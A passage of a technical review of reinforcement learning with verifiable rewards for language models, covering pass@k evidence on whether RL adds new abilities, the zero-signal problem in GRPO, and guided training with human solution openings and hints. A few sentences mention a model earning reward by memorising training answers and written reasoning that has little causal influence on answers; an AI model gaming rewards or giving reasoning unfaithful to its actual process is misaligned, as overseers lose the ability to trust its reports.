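| After RL, if the 20 rarely solved problems fall to zero | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| After RL, if the rarely solved problems rise to 10% and the unsolved ones to 5% | 51% | 87% | 100% |

The three trained models score almost the same on a single attempt. In the first outcome, the base model catches up when it gets enough attempts, so RL has only made the model more reliable. In the second, the base model overtakes the trained one between k = 8 and k = 16 attempts, because it still finds rare solutions that the trained model has lost. In the third, the trained model stays ahead and solves 20 problems that the base model can't.

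Crossing curves don't rule out new abilities. If the trained model could no longer solve any of the 20 rarely solved problems but could solve ten that the base model never solved, it would level off at 70% and the base model at 80%.

Whether an ability is new also depends on how many failed attempts count as "never". A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof by chance. RL can also greatly increase small probabilities. With a KL penalty of weight β and a score of 1 or 0, the ideal result of RL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). For β = 0.1, that turns a chance of one in a million into about 2%. In practice, RL learns only from the rollouts it samples, and it would almost never sample an answer that rare.

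### The evidence for a second ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by RLVR. On six maths tests, they drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning tests gave similar results.

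The lists of solved problems also suggest that reinforcement learning adds few new abilities. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner. That model scored higher than its base model at every k, so the comparison can detect new abilities when a teacher model supplies them.

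Their most detailed experiment supports a less absolute conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The base model's pass@1 was 10.2% and its pass@256 was 69.1%. After 150 training steps with GRPO, these figures were 25.1% and 68.3%, and five other RL algorithms gave pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH500, a sample of the MATH problems, all six trained versions scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256. Pass@256 fell clearly only with further training, reaching 63.9% by step 450, while pass@1 rose to 28.3%.

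Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the base model already contains the trained model's lines of reasoning. For two AIME problems, they measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions, which is a measure of how unlikely their tokens are, on average, under the base model. It was no higher than for solutions the base model often writes itself. But because perplexity is an average, it can miss a single unlikely step that a solution depends on. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, yet the base model would need about a million attempts, on average, to write it.

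### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 12% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely will benefit more from such luck than a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. With enough attempts, the base model could therefore overtake the trained model even if it gets the extra problems right only by luck.

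Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude lucky answers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times.

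The base model caught up when only final answers were graded, as Yue and colleagues had also found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are the better test, because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model had little or no advantage on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model already solved most problems within a few attempts, and none on Minerva.

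Wen and colleagues also explain how a verifier that checks only answers can improve reasoning. If a model reasons correctly on 10% of its attempts, and correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time, half of the right answers come from faulty reasoning. But with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average over all attempts is 0.18. Correct reasoning scores on average 0.72 above that and faulty reasoning 0.08 below it, so RL makes correct reasoning more likely. This argument assumes the model already reasons correctly on some attempts, so it explains why a model becomes more reliable but not how it could gain an ability it lacked.

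Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. A program can hardly pass a full test suite by luck, yet the curves crossed on programming tests too. The researchers also removed AIME 2024 problems the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They then read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. In five of the six clear AIME cases, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once, compared with four of six for the trained model. These samples are very small and come from a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Wen and colleagues tested one with 32 billion.

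The judge of the written reasoning may make mistakes or accept the trained model's style more readily, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short at each token and measuring how much its answer changed. After RLVR, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of 40 tasks. In many of these tasks the model could learn to answer without reasoning, so the problem may be smaller for competition maths. The influence reliably grew in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

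### Training too long on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace much of the drop in pass@k at large k to RL training on problems the model can already solve some of the time. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around 12.5%. At that rate, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is about 10⁻¹⁵, so more training on the problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. But it can concentrate the model's probability on the solutions it already produces most often, which may make it lose rare solutions to other problems.

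In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through the MATH training set 20 times. The share of problems it solved on at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%, so by the end most of the training went into problems from which the model had little left to learn. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

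According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RL helps on problems where the model's most common answer is right, and does harm where the model gives the right answer less often than a wrong one. The 20 rarely solved problems in the invented example are of the second kind.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues looked for new abilities directly by following problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The researchers then trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, using a form of RL that makes failed attempts less likely even when none succeed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. The result is encouraging, but eight failures don't show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 5% chance of success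 on each attempt would fail eight times in a row about two thirds of the time.

The full method gives the most weight to problems with no successes in eight rollouts, progressively less to those with one, two or three, and none to those with four or more. It also gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. The paper compares the method's pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm.

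| Test | Base model | REINFORCE | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Selective training prevented the loss on all four tests, but pass@256 rose noticeably only on AIME 2025, where ten percentage points are three of the 30 questions. The method also gave up some first-attempt accuracy, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. Both were well above the base model's 28.5%, so most of the gain in reliability doesn't depend on losing rare solutions.

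### Claims that the limit has moved

*ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as maths, and had ended before the model could really explore. *ProRL* reports new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledges a loss on pass@k. More training steps alone are not enough, since Yue and colleagues and Chen, Zheng and colleagues both found that pass@256 fell as training went on. Both groups trained on a single set of maths problems, so a wider range of tasks may matter more than longer training.

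Wen and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reports statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024. The trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test where guessing is of little use. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' programming results and suggests that the outcome depends on the models and the training recipe.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a larger shift, using five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find problems near or beyond the model's limit. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for such problems, and then ran GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

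Average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models on three maths tests, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. Of these, 226 became solvable, but 38 cases that the base models had solved became unsolved, which left a total of 350.

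It is hard to tell how much RL contributed, because Cai and colleagues didn't test a model trained on the teacher's solutions without RL, and the DeepSeek-R1 comparison shows that a teacher can raise pass@k at every k. The experiment by Cai and colleagues is evidence that RL combined with a little outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Some of the base models' scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 16.7% in 256 attempts. The older Qwen2.5-7B solved 40% in 256 attempts. Something other than mathematical ability, such as a limit on answer length, may have held back the DeepSeek model, which is the stronger of the two. Training could then have raised its score by making its answers shorter or easier for the checker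 to read. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues used a more lenient rule for finding the final answer in their own tests, the base model's score rose on every test.

Chance also makes some problems look newly solvable. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of staying unsolved through 256 attempts. If researchers test the same model twice, such a problem will go from unsolved to solved 25% of the time, and from solved to unsolved equally often. The net change is therefore more informative than the number of problems gained. In Cai and colleagues' results, the net change is 188 cases, too many to attribute to chance.

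### New combinations of old skills

A model can also learn to solve new problems by getting better at steps it already knows. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the chance becomes 0.9^20, or 12%. At $300 per attempt, the expected cost of a solution falls from about $315 million to about $2,500. A problem that was too expensive to solve with the base model is now practical to solve, even though the model has learned no new steps.

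*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases its account of RLVR on this "multiplicative barrier". It reports that RL-trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models outperformed their base models at every value of k it tested.

This approach can also help with problems on which every rollout fails. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that learning can transfer to harder tasks that the base model couldn't solve.

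Synthetic tasks allow a cleaner test, because researchers control what the model has already learned. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two starting points for RL, using up to 512 attempts per problem. One model had learned the component skills separately. After RL, its lead over the version without RL grew at high numbers of attempts, which suggests that RL had taught it to combine the skills. The other model had memorised the combined task during SFT. RL made it more reliable, but the version without RL caught up by 32 attempts. RL can therefore teach a new ability or only make an existing one more reliable, depending on what the model already knows.

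In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a model that can search a set of documents. Some of their questions need two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model has to find the director's name and then look that person up. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, using either RL or SFT on expert demonstrations, and gave each version 64 attempts at new questions.

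On 100 questions that needed searches in sequence, the base model solved 77, the RL version 81 and the SFT version 73. RL gained five questions that the base model had missed and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least this favourable to RL would occur 11% of the time. There is stronger evidence of a difference between RL and SFT, since the RL version solved nine questions that the SFT version missed and missed only one that it solved. On 100 maths problems, which weren't part of the training, RL gained three and lost three.

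Zhai and colleagues found that RL had mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already had, and that the improvement came from how the model used the information it retrieved. The two sides of the dispute can therefore agree about what RL does to a model but disagree about whether the result is a new ability.

### What the dispute has settled by late 2026

Ordinary RLVR on maths problems, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, and the model often loses some rare solutions. Stopping earlier or training less on solved problems avoids much of this loss. RL can also combine skills that a model has learned separately, so the claim that it can never extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model no longer looks tenable. The evidence for such gains is thinner on natural tasks, where it consists of a few questions in small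 tests or comes from training that included a teacher's solutions.

None of these experiments used a model above 32 billion parameters, and the companies with the largest models haven't published comparable tests of them before and after RL. A convincing test would use a large model and a kind of problem invented after its pretraining. If the base model failed 100,000 times on one such problem, its success rate there would almost certainly be below 0.003%. Researchers would then train the model with RL on easier problems of the same kind, without any outside solutions, and test it on new hard ones. If it solved them within a few hundred attempts, RL would have enabled it to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in any practical number of samples.

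## What happens on problems the model never solves, and do human solutions help?

A model can't learn directly through RL from a problem it never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. Human solutions can get learning started, but the results depend heavily on how developers use them. In the main experiment on this question, a model trained to write out human solutions did far worse than one trained by RL alone. A model that practised finishing solutions people had started did better than both.

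### Why eight failures produce no update

In GRPO, the difference between a rollout's score and its group's average is the rollout's advantage,

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G,

where r_i is the verifier's score and G is the number of rollouts. Training then moves the model's weights in the direction

Σ A_i · ∇ ln π(y_i | x),

where each gradient points towards weights that make rollout y_i more likely. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and so is the whole sum. A KL penalty still has an effect, but it only pulls the model back towards its reference copy.

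Eight successes also cancel out, so a group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. *AutoScaffold* (2026) gives the formula from which this probability follows. For a success rate p, it is

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

which is close to G · p when p is very small. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and with eight rollouts, u is 0.08%, so a useful group comes about once in 1,250 visits to the problem. Larger groups don't make this cheaper. With 64 rollouts, a useful group is about eight times as likely, but each visit also costs eight times as much. A hint that raises the success rate to 5% makes u equal to 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. One visit in three is then useful, roughly 420 times as many as without the hint.

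Such problems are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved fewer than half the problems in a widely used maths training set even with 32 attempts at each. Many training systems discard problems on which every attempt fails, to save computation. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) uses the term "learning cliff" for the point at which RL can get nothing more from the remaining problems. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) notes that ordinary GRPO can get past that point only indirectly, when training on other problems changes weights that also matter for the hard ones.

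*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout fails and a model's relative performance during training. This is limited evidence that the stall on these problems holds a model back, since a better model fails fewer problems anyway. Showing that it does requires an experiment that removes the stall.

### Changing the RL objective

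Qu and colleagues chose 256 maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, because a problem can look hard when the model has only run out of tokens. They then tried several standard ways to increase exploration in RL.

One was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. This should produce more varied attempts, but the share of problems with at least one success in eight attempts stayed close to that of plain RL. Entropy also rose sharply early in training, and the model never recovered.

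Another approach was looser clipping. GRPO normally clips, or limits, how much an update can raise a token's probability. Raising the limit should help the model learn more from a rare success. But the model solved no more problems, and entropy again grew out of control. Qu and colleagues explain that one update is too small to teach the model a whole unlikely solution, but large enough to make previously likely tokens less likely. Over many updates, the model's output becomes more random without the model learning the solution.

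Qu and colleagues also trained the model to maximise pass@k, so that it would get credit for one success among several varied attempts. When one of eight attempts is correct and k = 4, their method gives each wrong attempt 43% as much reward as the correct one. This discourages the model from settling on a single approach too early, but it also makes the successful attempt stand out less. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward is still zero. The model solved fewer hard problems as they increased k.

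All these changes affect what the model learns from its attempts or how varied those attempts are, but none of them gives the model any information about how to solve the problem.

### Easy problems and ray interference

Qu and colleagues also trained the model on easier problems, so that it might combine what it learned from them to solve the hard ones. When they added 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, the number of hard problems it could solve rose faster at first but levelled off lower than with training on the hard problems alone. Adding problems that it solved about 60% of the time worked even less well.

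They attribute this to ray interference, an effect that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes in RL systems generally. Such a system produces its own training data, so it gets the most reward to learn from on tasks it already does well. It therefore tends to learn one task at a time, with plateaus in between, even when learning several together would be better.

By the formula for useful groups, 94% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures when the success rate is 30%. At 0.57%, the base model's average on the hard set, at most 4.5% do. The easy problems therefore produce about twenty times as many useful groups each time the model attempts them. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, updates from the easy ones largely determine how it changes.

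To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem, either alone or with one easy problem. With the hard problem alone, the model made no progress until it solved the problem by luck, and then it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one considerably. A closely related easy problem slowed it less, although the model had solved both easy problems about equally often before training. The interference therefore depends on the easy problem's content as well as its difficulty.

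In the larger experiment, the model may also have done worse on the hard problems because it spent less of its training on them. If two runs are equally long, adding 1,000 easy problems to 256 hard ones means the model trains on each hard problem about a fifth as often. That alone would slow learning, but it doesn't readily explain why progress levelled off.

### Letting the model finish a human solution

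Qu and colleagues then used human solutions as a starting point for the model's own attempts, a method they call Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE). "Privileged" means that the model sees information in training that it won't have in use. "On-policy" means that it still learns from text it wrote itself. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the human solution to a hard problem at several evenly spaced points, and give the model each opening section in turn.
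2. Keep the shortest opening from which the model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, use a randomly chosen opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Put this opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study it, identify the steps it contains, and complete the solution.
4. Run ordinary RL on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening.

RL never trains the model to write the opening. The verifier scores the final answer, and only the model's continuation becomes more or less likely.

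One of the problems asks for the smallest number λ such that, for any positive numbers a₁ to a_n arranged in a circle, the sum of all terms

a_i / √(a_i² + a_{i+1}² + … + a_{i+k}²)

is at most λ, where n is at least 4k. The opening suggests finding a lower bound first, by setting a_i = x^(i−1) for a small x. Each number is then much smaller than the one before it, so the first n − k terms are close to 1. The last k terms are close to 0, because their denominators include a₁ = 1. The sum therefore approaches n − k, and λ can't be smaller than that. The opening stops before working this out, and the model still has to find out whether any other choice gives a larger sum.

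The opening has to be short because the model will eventually work without it. If it contained nearly the whole solution, the model would succeed almost every time but practise only the last few steps.

### Why practice with help can improve unaided attempts

A model could learn to finish human solutions without getting better at starting them. Qu and colleagues explain why training with the opening of a human solution also helps the model when it isn't given the opening. They divide a solution into two parts, reaching a promising position and succeeding from there. The opening takes the model to such a position, where it succeeds often enough for RL to improve the second part. After this training, a model working without the opening only has to reach a similar position by itself.

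For example, a model might reach a good position once in 500 unaided attempts and finish correctly from there 5% of the time, for an overall success rate of 1 in 10,000. If guided practice raises the finishing rate to 80%, the overall rate becomes 1 in 625, even though the model is no better at reaching that position. With eight rollouts per visit to the problem, an unaided group then contains a success about once in 79 visits instead of once in 1,250. RL can then start to reinforce good openings too.

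Qu and colleagues think this is easier with reasoning models because they often revisit earlier steps, check them or start again. When a model does so after a human-written opening, it works through the early part of the problem in its own words, so it practises from positions it might also reach alone.

If going back over early steps is what makes the skill transfer, discouraging it should weaken the transfer. The researchers tested this by changing the instruction to tell the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the opening. The model did better on problems with the opening but worse on the same problems without it, as the explanation predicts. This shows that success with help is a poor guide to success without it. It doesn't prove that revisiting early steps caused the transfer, because the new instruction may have changed the model's reasoning in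 other ways too.

For the λ problem, Qu and colleagues also compared solutions that the trained models wrote without help. The model trained with the original instruction looked for extreme cases and considered the ratios between neighbouring numbers, much as in the human opening, but with a different sequence. The model trained with the modified instruction took a different approach. This is a single example, so it mainly illustrates what transfer looks like.

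### What the human solutions added

Qu and colleagues tested every version without hints. The table shows results on the hard problems and on HMMT 2025, a difficult competition for school students.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 29.06% |
| Plain RL | 13.55% | 32.89% | 31.04% |
| Guided RL (POPE) | 15.50% | 42.53% | 37.81% |
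| SFT on full human solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 24.50% |
| SFT on human openings with the model's own correct endings | 5.14% | 24.50% | 30.08% |
| Plain RL with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.24% | 25.12% | 37.03% |
| Guided RL with 1,000 easy problems added | 13.98% | 36.42% | 40.45% |

Human solutions failed as training targets. The model fine-tuned on full solutions did slightly better than the base model on the hard set, but much worse than plain RL, and on HMMT it fell below the base model. Qu and colleagues found no good point to stop fine-tuning. With long training, the model memorised the solutions and later explored too little. With short training, it did not write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, attributes this to the concise form of written solutions,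 which makes them very hard to learn from even though they are correct. Simonds and Lau's results with official competition solutions support the same conclusion.

The fifth row is the most informative comparison because its SFT data combined the same openings as POPE with endings that the model had written itself. The main difference is that SFT trained the model to produce the openings, while POPE only let the model read them. POPE reached a pass@1 three times as high. However, Qu and colleagues introduce both SFT versions as SFT followed by RL but discuss the results as if they came from SFT alone, so it is unclear whether RL followed. If it didn't, part of the gap comes from the missing RL rather than from how the openings were used. In a separate test, though, a model trained with the second kind of SFT and then RL still solved clearly fewer hard problems than one trained with POPE.

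Human solutions helped as guidance, but most of the gain in pass@1 came from plain RL, which raised it by 13 percentage points. Guidance added another two. Guidance made more difference to how many problems the model could solve at all. Given sixteen attempts at each problem, the model would on average solve about 84 of the 256 problems after plain RL and about 109 after guided RL.

Plain RL could make so much progress because the base model could still occasionally solve "hard" problems. When Qu and colleagues sampled new attempts, 0.57% of them succeeded. At that success rate, the model has a 48% chance of failing a problem 128 times in a row, so the selection would have included many such problems. If every problem had that rate, each pass through the set would produce about eleven groups of attempts with at least one success, which is enough for RL to get started.

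The easy problems mainly made the model less reliable. When 1,000 of them were added to plain RL, pass@16 on the hard set fell from 32.89% to 25.12%, while pass@1 fell from 13.55% to 2.24%. The model could still occasionally solve many of the hard problems, but it had stopped getting better at them. Adding guidance restored pass@1 to 13.98%. This may be the most practically important result, because developers normally train on problems of mixed difficulty.

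The hard-set scores have a serious limitation because the model trained on those problems, and a verifier that checks only final answers can reward it for memorizing the 256 answers. The HMMT results ease this concern somewhat, since guided RL scored nearly seven percentage points higher than plain RL. With the easy problems added, that lead was about three points, and the two methods were almost equal on AIME 2025, at 62.01% and 61.88%. Solving more of the hard training problems therefore brought no clear benefit on an easier competition.

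All these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, so other researchers' tests carry a good deal of weight.

### Tests by other researchers

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built their own version of POPE in *Off-Context GRPO*, using openings from the human-written solutions in MATH. They started with 595 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times each, and ran each kind of training three times.

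| Training | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@16 | Average pass@1 on three other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.7% | 4.7% | 26.8% |
| Plain RL | 1.0% | 7.0% | 27.8% |
| Guided RL (their version of POPE) | 6.8% | 13.2% | 30.3% |

This result supports the claim that human openings help. But plain RL achieved almost nothing here, unlike in Qu and colleagues' experiments, although the base models had similar success rates. Shorter training may explain part of the difference. Agrawal and colleagues made four passes through the problems with 16 rollouts each, or 64 attempts per problem, which leaves little time to build on a lucky success. They also used a different model and updated only a small set of added weights.

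Guidance transferred less well in smaller models. With a 3-billion-parameter model, guided RL raised pass@1 on the training problems to 6.1%, versus 1.0% for plain RL. On the other tests, guided RL led by only half a point, 24.0% to 23.5%. Most of what the model learned from guidance apparently applied only to the training problems. This comparison comes from one run of each method.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the method has a flaw in its objective. RL with an opening maximises the success rate given the problem and the opening, while users care about the success rate given the problem alone. To correct for this, one can multiply the credit for each guided rollout y by

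π(y | x) / π(y | x, opening),

the probability of writing it without the opening divided by the probability with it. A success that the model could hardly have produced alone then counts for little. On average, a guided success keeps a share p/q of its credit, where p is the success rate without the opening and q the rate with it. With p at 1 in 10,000 and q at 5%, that is 0.2%. Taken literally, then, the correction removes nearly all of the positive signal that the opening created.

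In practice, Agrawal and colleagues apply the correction one token at a time, which should preserve more of the credit because many tokens are about as likely with the opening as without it. With this correction, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.7% on the other tests, up from 30.3% with their uncorrected version of POPE. The corrected 3-billion-parameter model solved only 1.3% of the training problems on a single attempt, but its 25.2% on the other tests was higher than the score of the version that had solved 6.1% of the training problems. A model's score on the hard problems it trained on may therefore not reflect how much it has learned.

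*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) provides further support, using openings of solutions by DeepSeek-R1 rather than by people. The method keeps adjusting the length of the opening so that the model succeeds about half the time, and removes it by the end of training. On new problems from the same difficult collection, Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.2%, compared with 36.2% when the openings stayed the same length and 30.1% after plain RL with the same computation. About 17% of the problems that the base model had failed sixteen times became solvable in one attempt, though sixteen failures don't show that a problem was out of reach. Beliaev worked alone and hasn't released the training code, so these large gains still need an independent check.

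### Where an opening isn't enough

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, found a case where the lesson about human solutions seems to reverse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on difficult logic puzzles, using openings written by a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On Survo, a number puzzle, the base model and a model trained with plain RL each succeeded on 0.05% of attempts. Training with POPE-style openings gave 0.03%, while SFT on the larger model's complete solutions, followed by RL, gave 39.77%.

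When Yang and colleagues took openings only from correct solutions, the success rate was still 0.14%, so wrong steps in the openings weren't the main cause. The rate rose to 59.05% when they also trained the model to predict the openings.

The two-part account of transfer helps explain this. The model's overall success rate is its chance of reaching a promising position multiplied by its chance of finishing from there. If it almost never reaches such a position alone, getting better at finishing hardly helps. Training on the opening raises its chance of reaching one. This may have worked here, when it failed for Qu and colleagues, because the text came from a related reasoning model that writes out its steps at length. Du and colleagues likewise found that a reasoning model's solutions were far better training targets than human ones.

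Yang and colleagues tested a loose version of POPE. They used openings of up to 4,096 tokens instead of looking for the shortest one that worked, and gave them to only two of every eight rollouts. On hard maths problems, their results followed the same order as those of Qu and colleagues. On new problems from the same collection, the base model scored 5.04%, SFT followed by RL 8.82%, plain RL 20.70% and training with openings 22.09%. Plain RL again produced a large gain, and guidance added a little more.

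Qu and colleagues expected this kind of limit. On still harder problems, they write, a model may lack the knowledge it needs, so giving it the start of a solution may not be enough. A student who has never learned modular arithmetic, for example, won't get far from a correct first line about remainders. They suggest that developers may then have to turn the human solution into something the model can learn to write, without the memorisation that spoiled ordinary SFT. The Survo result shows that this can work when the solutions come from a similar model, but whether it can work with solutions written by people is still an open question.

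## Which other kinds of human help work, and can a stronger model replace them?

Besides writing the openings of solutions, people can give a model edited examples before RL starts, correct it in the middle of an attempt, or write hints. Each of these can work, and a model can often provide the help instead. The helper may not need to be better at the task than the model it helps, as long as it has a correct solution to work from, which nobody has for unsolved problems.

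### Editing examples before RL starts

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base, one with starting examples and one without. The one without, R1-Zero, went straight to RL, with rewards for correct answers and for following a fixed format. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's report. But its solutions were hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese.

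R1's training began with SFT on several thousand worked solutions, which people mostly edited rather than wrote. Most of the solutions started as R1-Zero's output. DeepSeek's developers kept solutions with correct answers, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style. A language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.

At first the examples made the model worse at maths. After SFT on them alone, it scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, nearly 19 points below R1-Zero. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it scored 71.7%, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%. RL on reasoning problems then brought the AIME score back to 74.0%, and more SFT and RL raised it to 79.8% in the finished R1, ahead of R1-Zero by less than one question on a 30-question test. The starting examples seem to have made the model easier to use but not much better at maths. They weren't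 the only reason it became more readable, because the RL stage also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language.

### Correcting the model's own attempt

An annotator can also let the model write a solution, find the first wrong line, replace it, and have the model continue from there. Suppose a model working on 7^2026 writes that the last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four steps. The annotator deletes everything from that line onwards and writes "7^4 ends in 401, so the last three digits don't repeat after four steps." The model then looks for the real cycle itself.

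Correcting only the wrong steps takes much less human writing than a full solution. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, only 11% of its attempts have no mistakes. If an annotator corrects each mistake before the model continues, every attempt ends in a correct solution, and the annotator writes an average of two of the ten steps. The model writes the rest, which avoids much of the mismatch in style that makes human solutions poor training targets.

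The corrections also address mistakes the model actually makes. DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) similarly collects an expert's advice in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to, which addresses the exposure bias of SFT. But someone has to find the first wrong line, which is slow in an attempt of 30,000 tokens, and the model's typical mistakes change as it improves.

In robotics, people can intervene during an attempt. HIL-SERL, a system that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, trains robot arms on physical tasks such as inserting a memory module into a circuit board. An operator watches and takes over when the arm is heading for failure, and the system learns by RL from both the operator's actions and its own. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, it reached success rates at or near 100% on most tasks. On average, it succeeded about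 twice as often as systems that learned by imitation and finished 1.8 times as fast.

RL can become faster than the human operators because later successes usually count for less in its objective. If the value of success falls by 1% with each time step, a success after 100 steps counts as 0.37 and one after 56 steps as 0.57. Imitation doesn't reward speed and tends to copy the pace of the demonstrations. The comparison suggests that HIL-SERL became faster than its operators, but it doesn't test them directly against each other.

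A later system, Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025), combines demonstrations, live corrections and the robot's own attempts in one large pretrained model. On some of its hardest tasks, the full training method more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In both systems, operators could improve a robot by noticing trouble and steering the robot away from it, even when they couldn't have shown it the fastest way to do the task.

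### Hints and the square root of the search

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, put part of a solution into the prompt during RL, much as POPE does. They also proved a theorem about problems outside the model's reach. For a question q and a small number δ, they define the model's capacity set as the smallest set of answers whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ. If no training question has a correct answer in its capacity set, the model's success rate on each question is at most δ. By the theorem, there is then still a substantial chance that RL has not changed the model at all after about 1/δ attempts.

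If δ is 1 in 10,000, for example, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is at least 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Suppose the solution has two halves and the model finds each with probability 1/100. If the prompt contains the first half, one attempt in 100 succeeds, so the hint reduces the search from about 10,000 attempts to about the square root of that number, 100.

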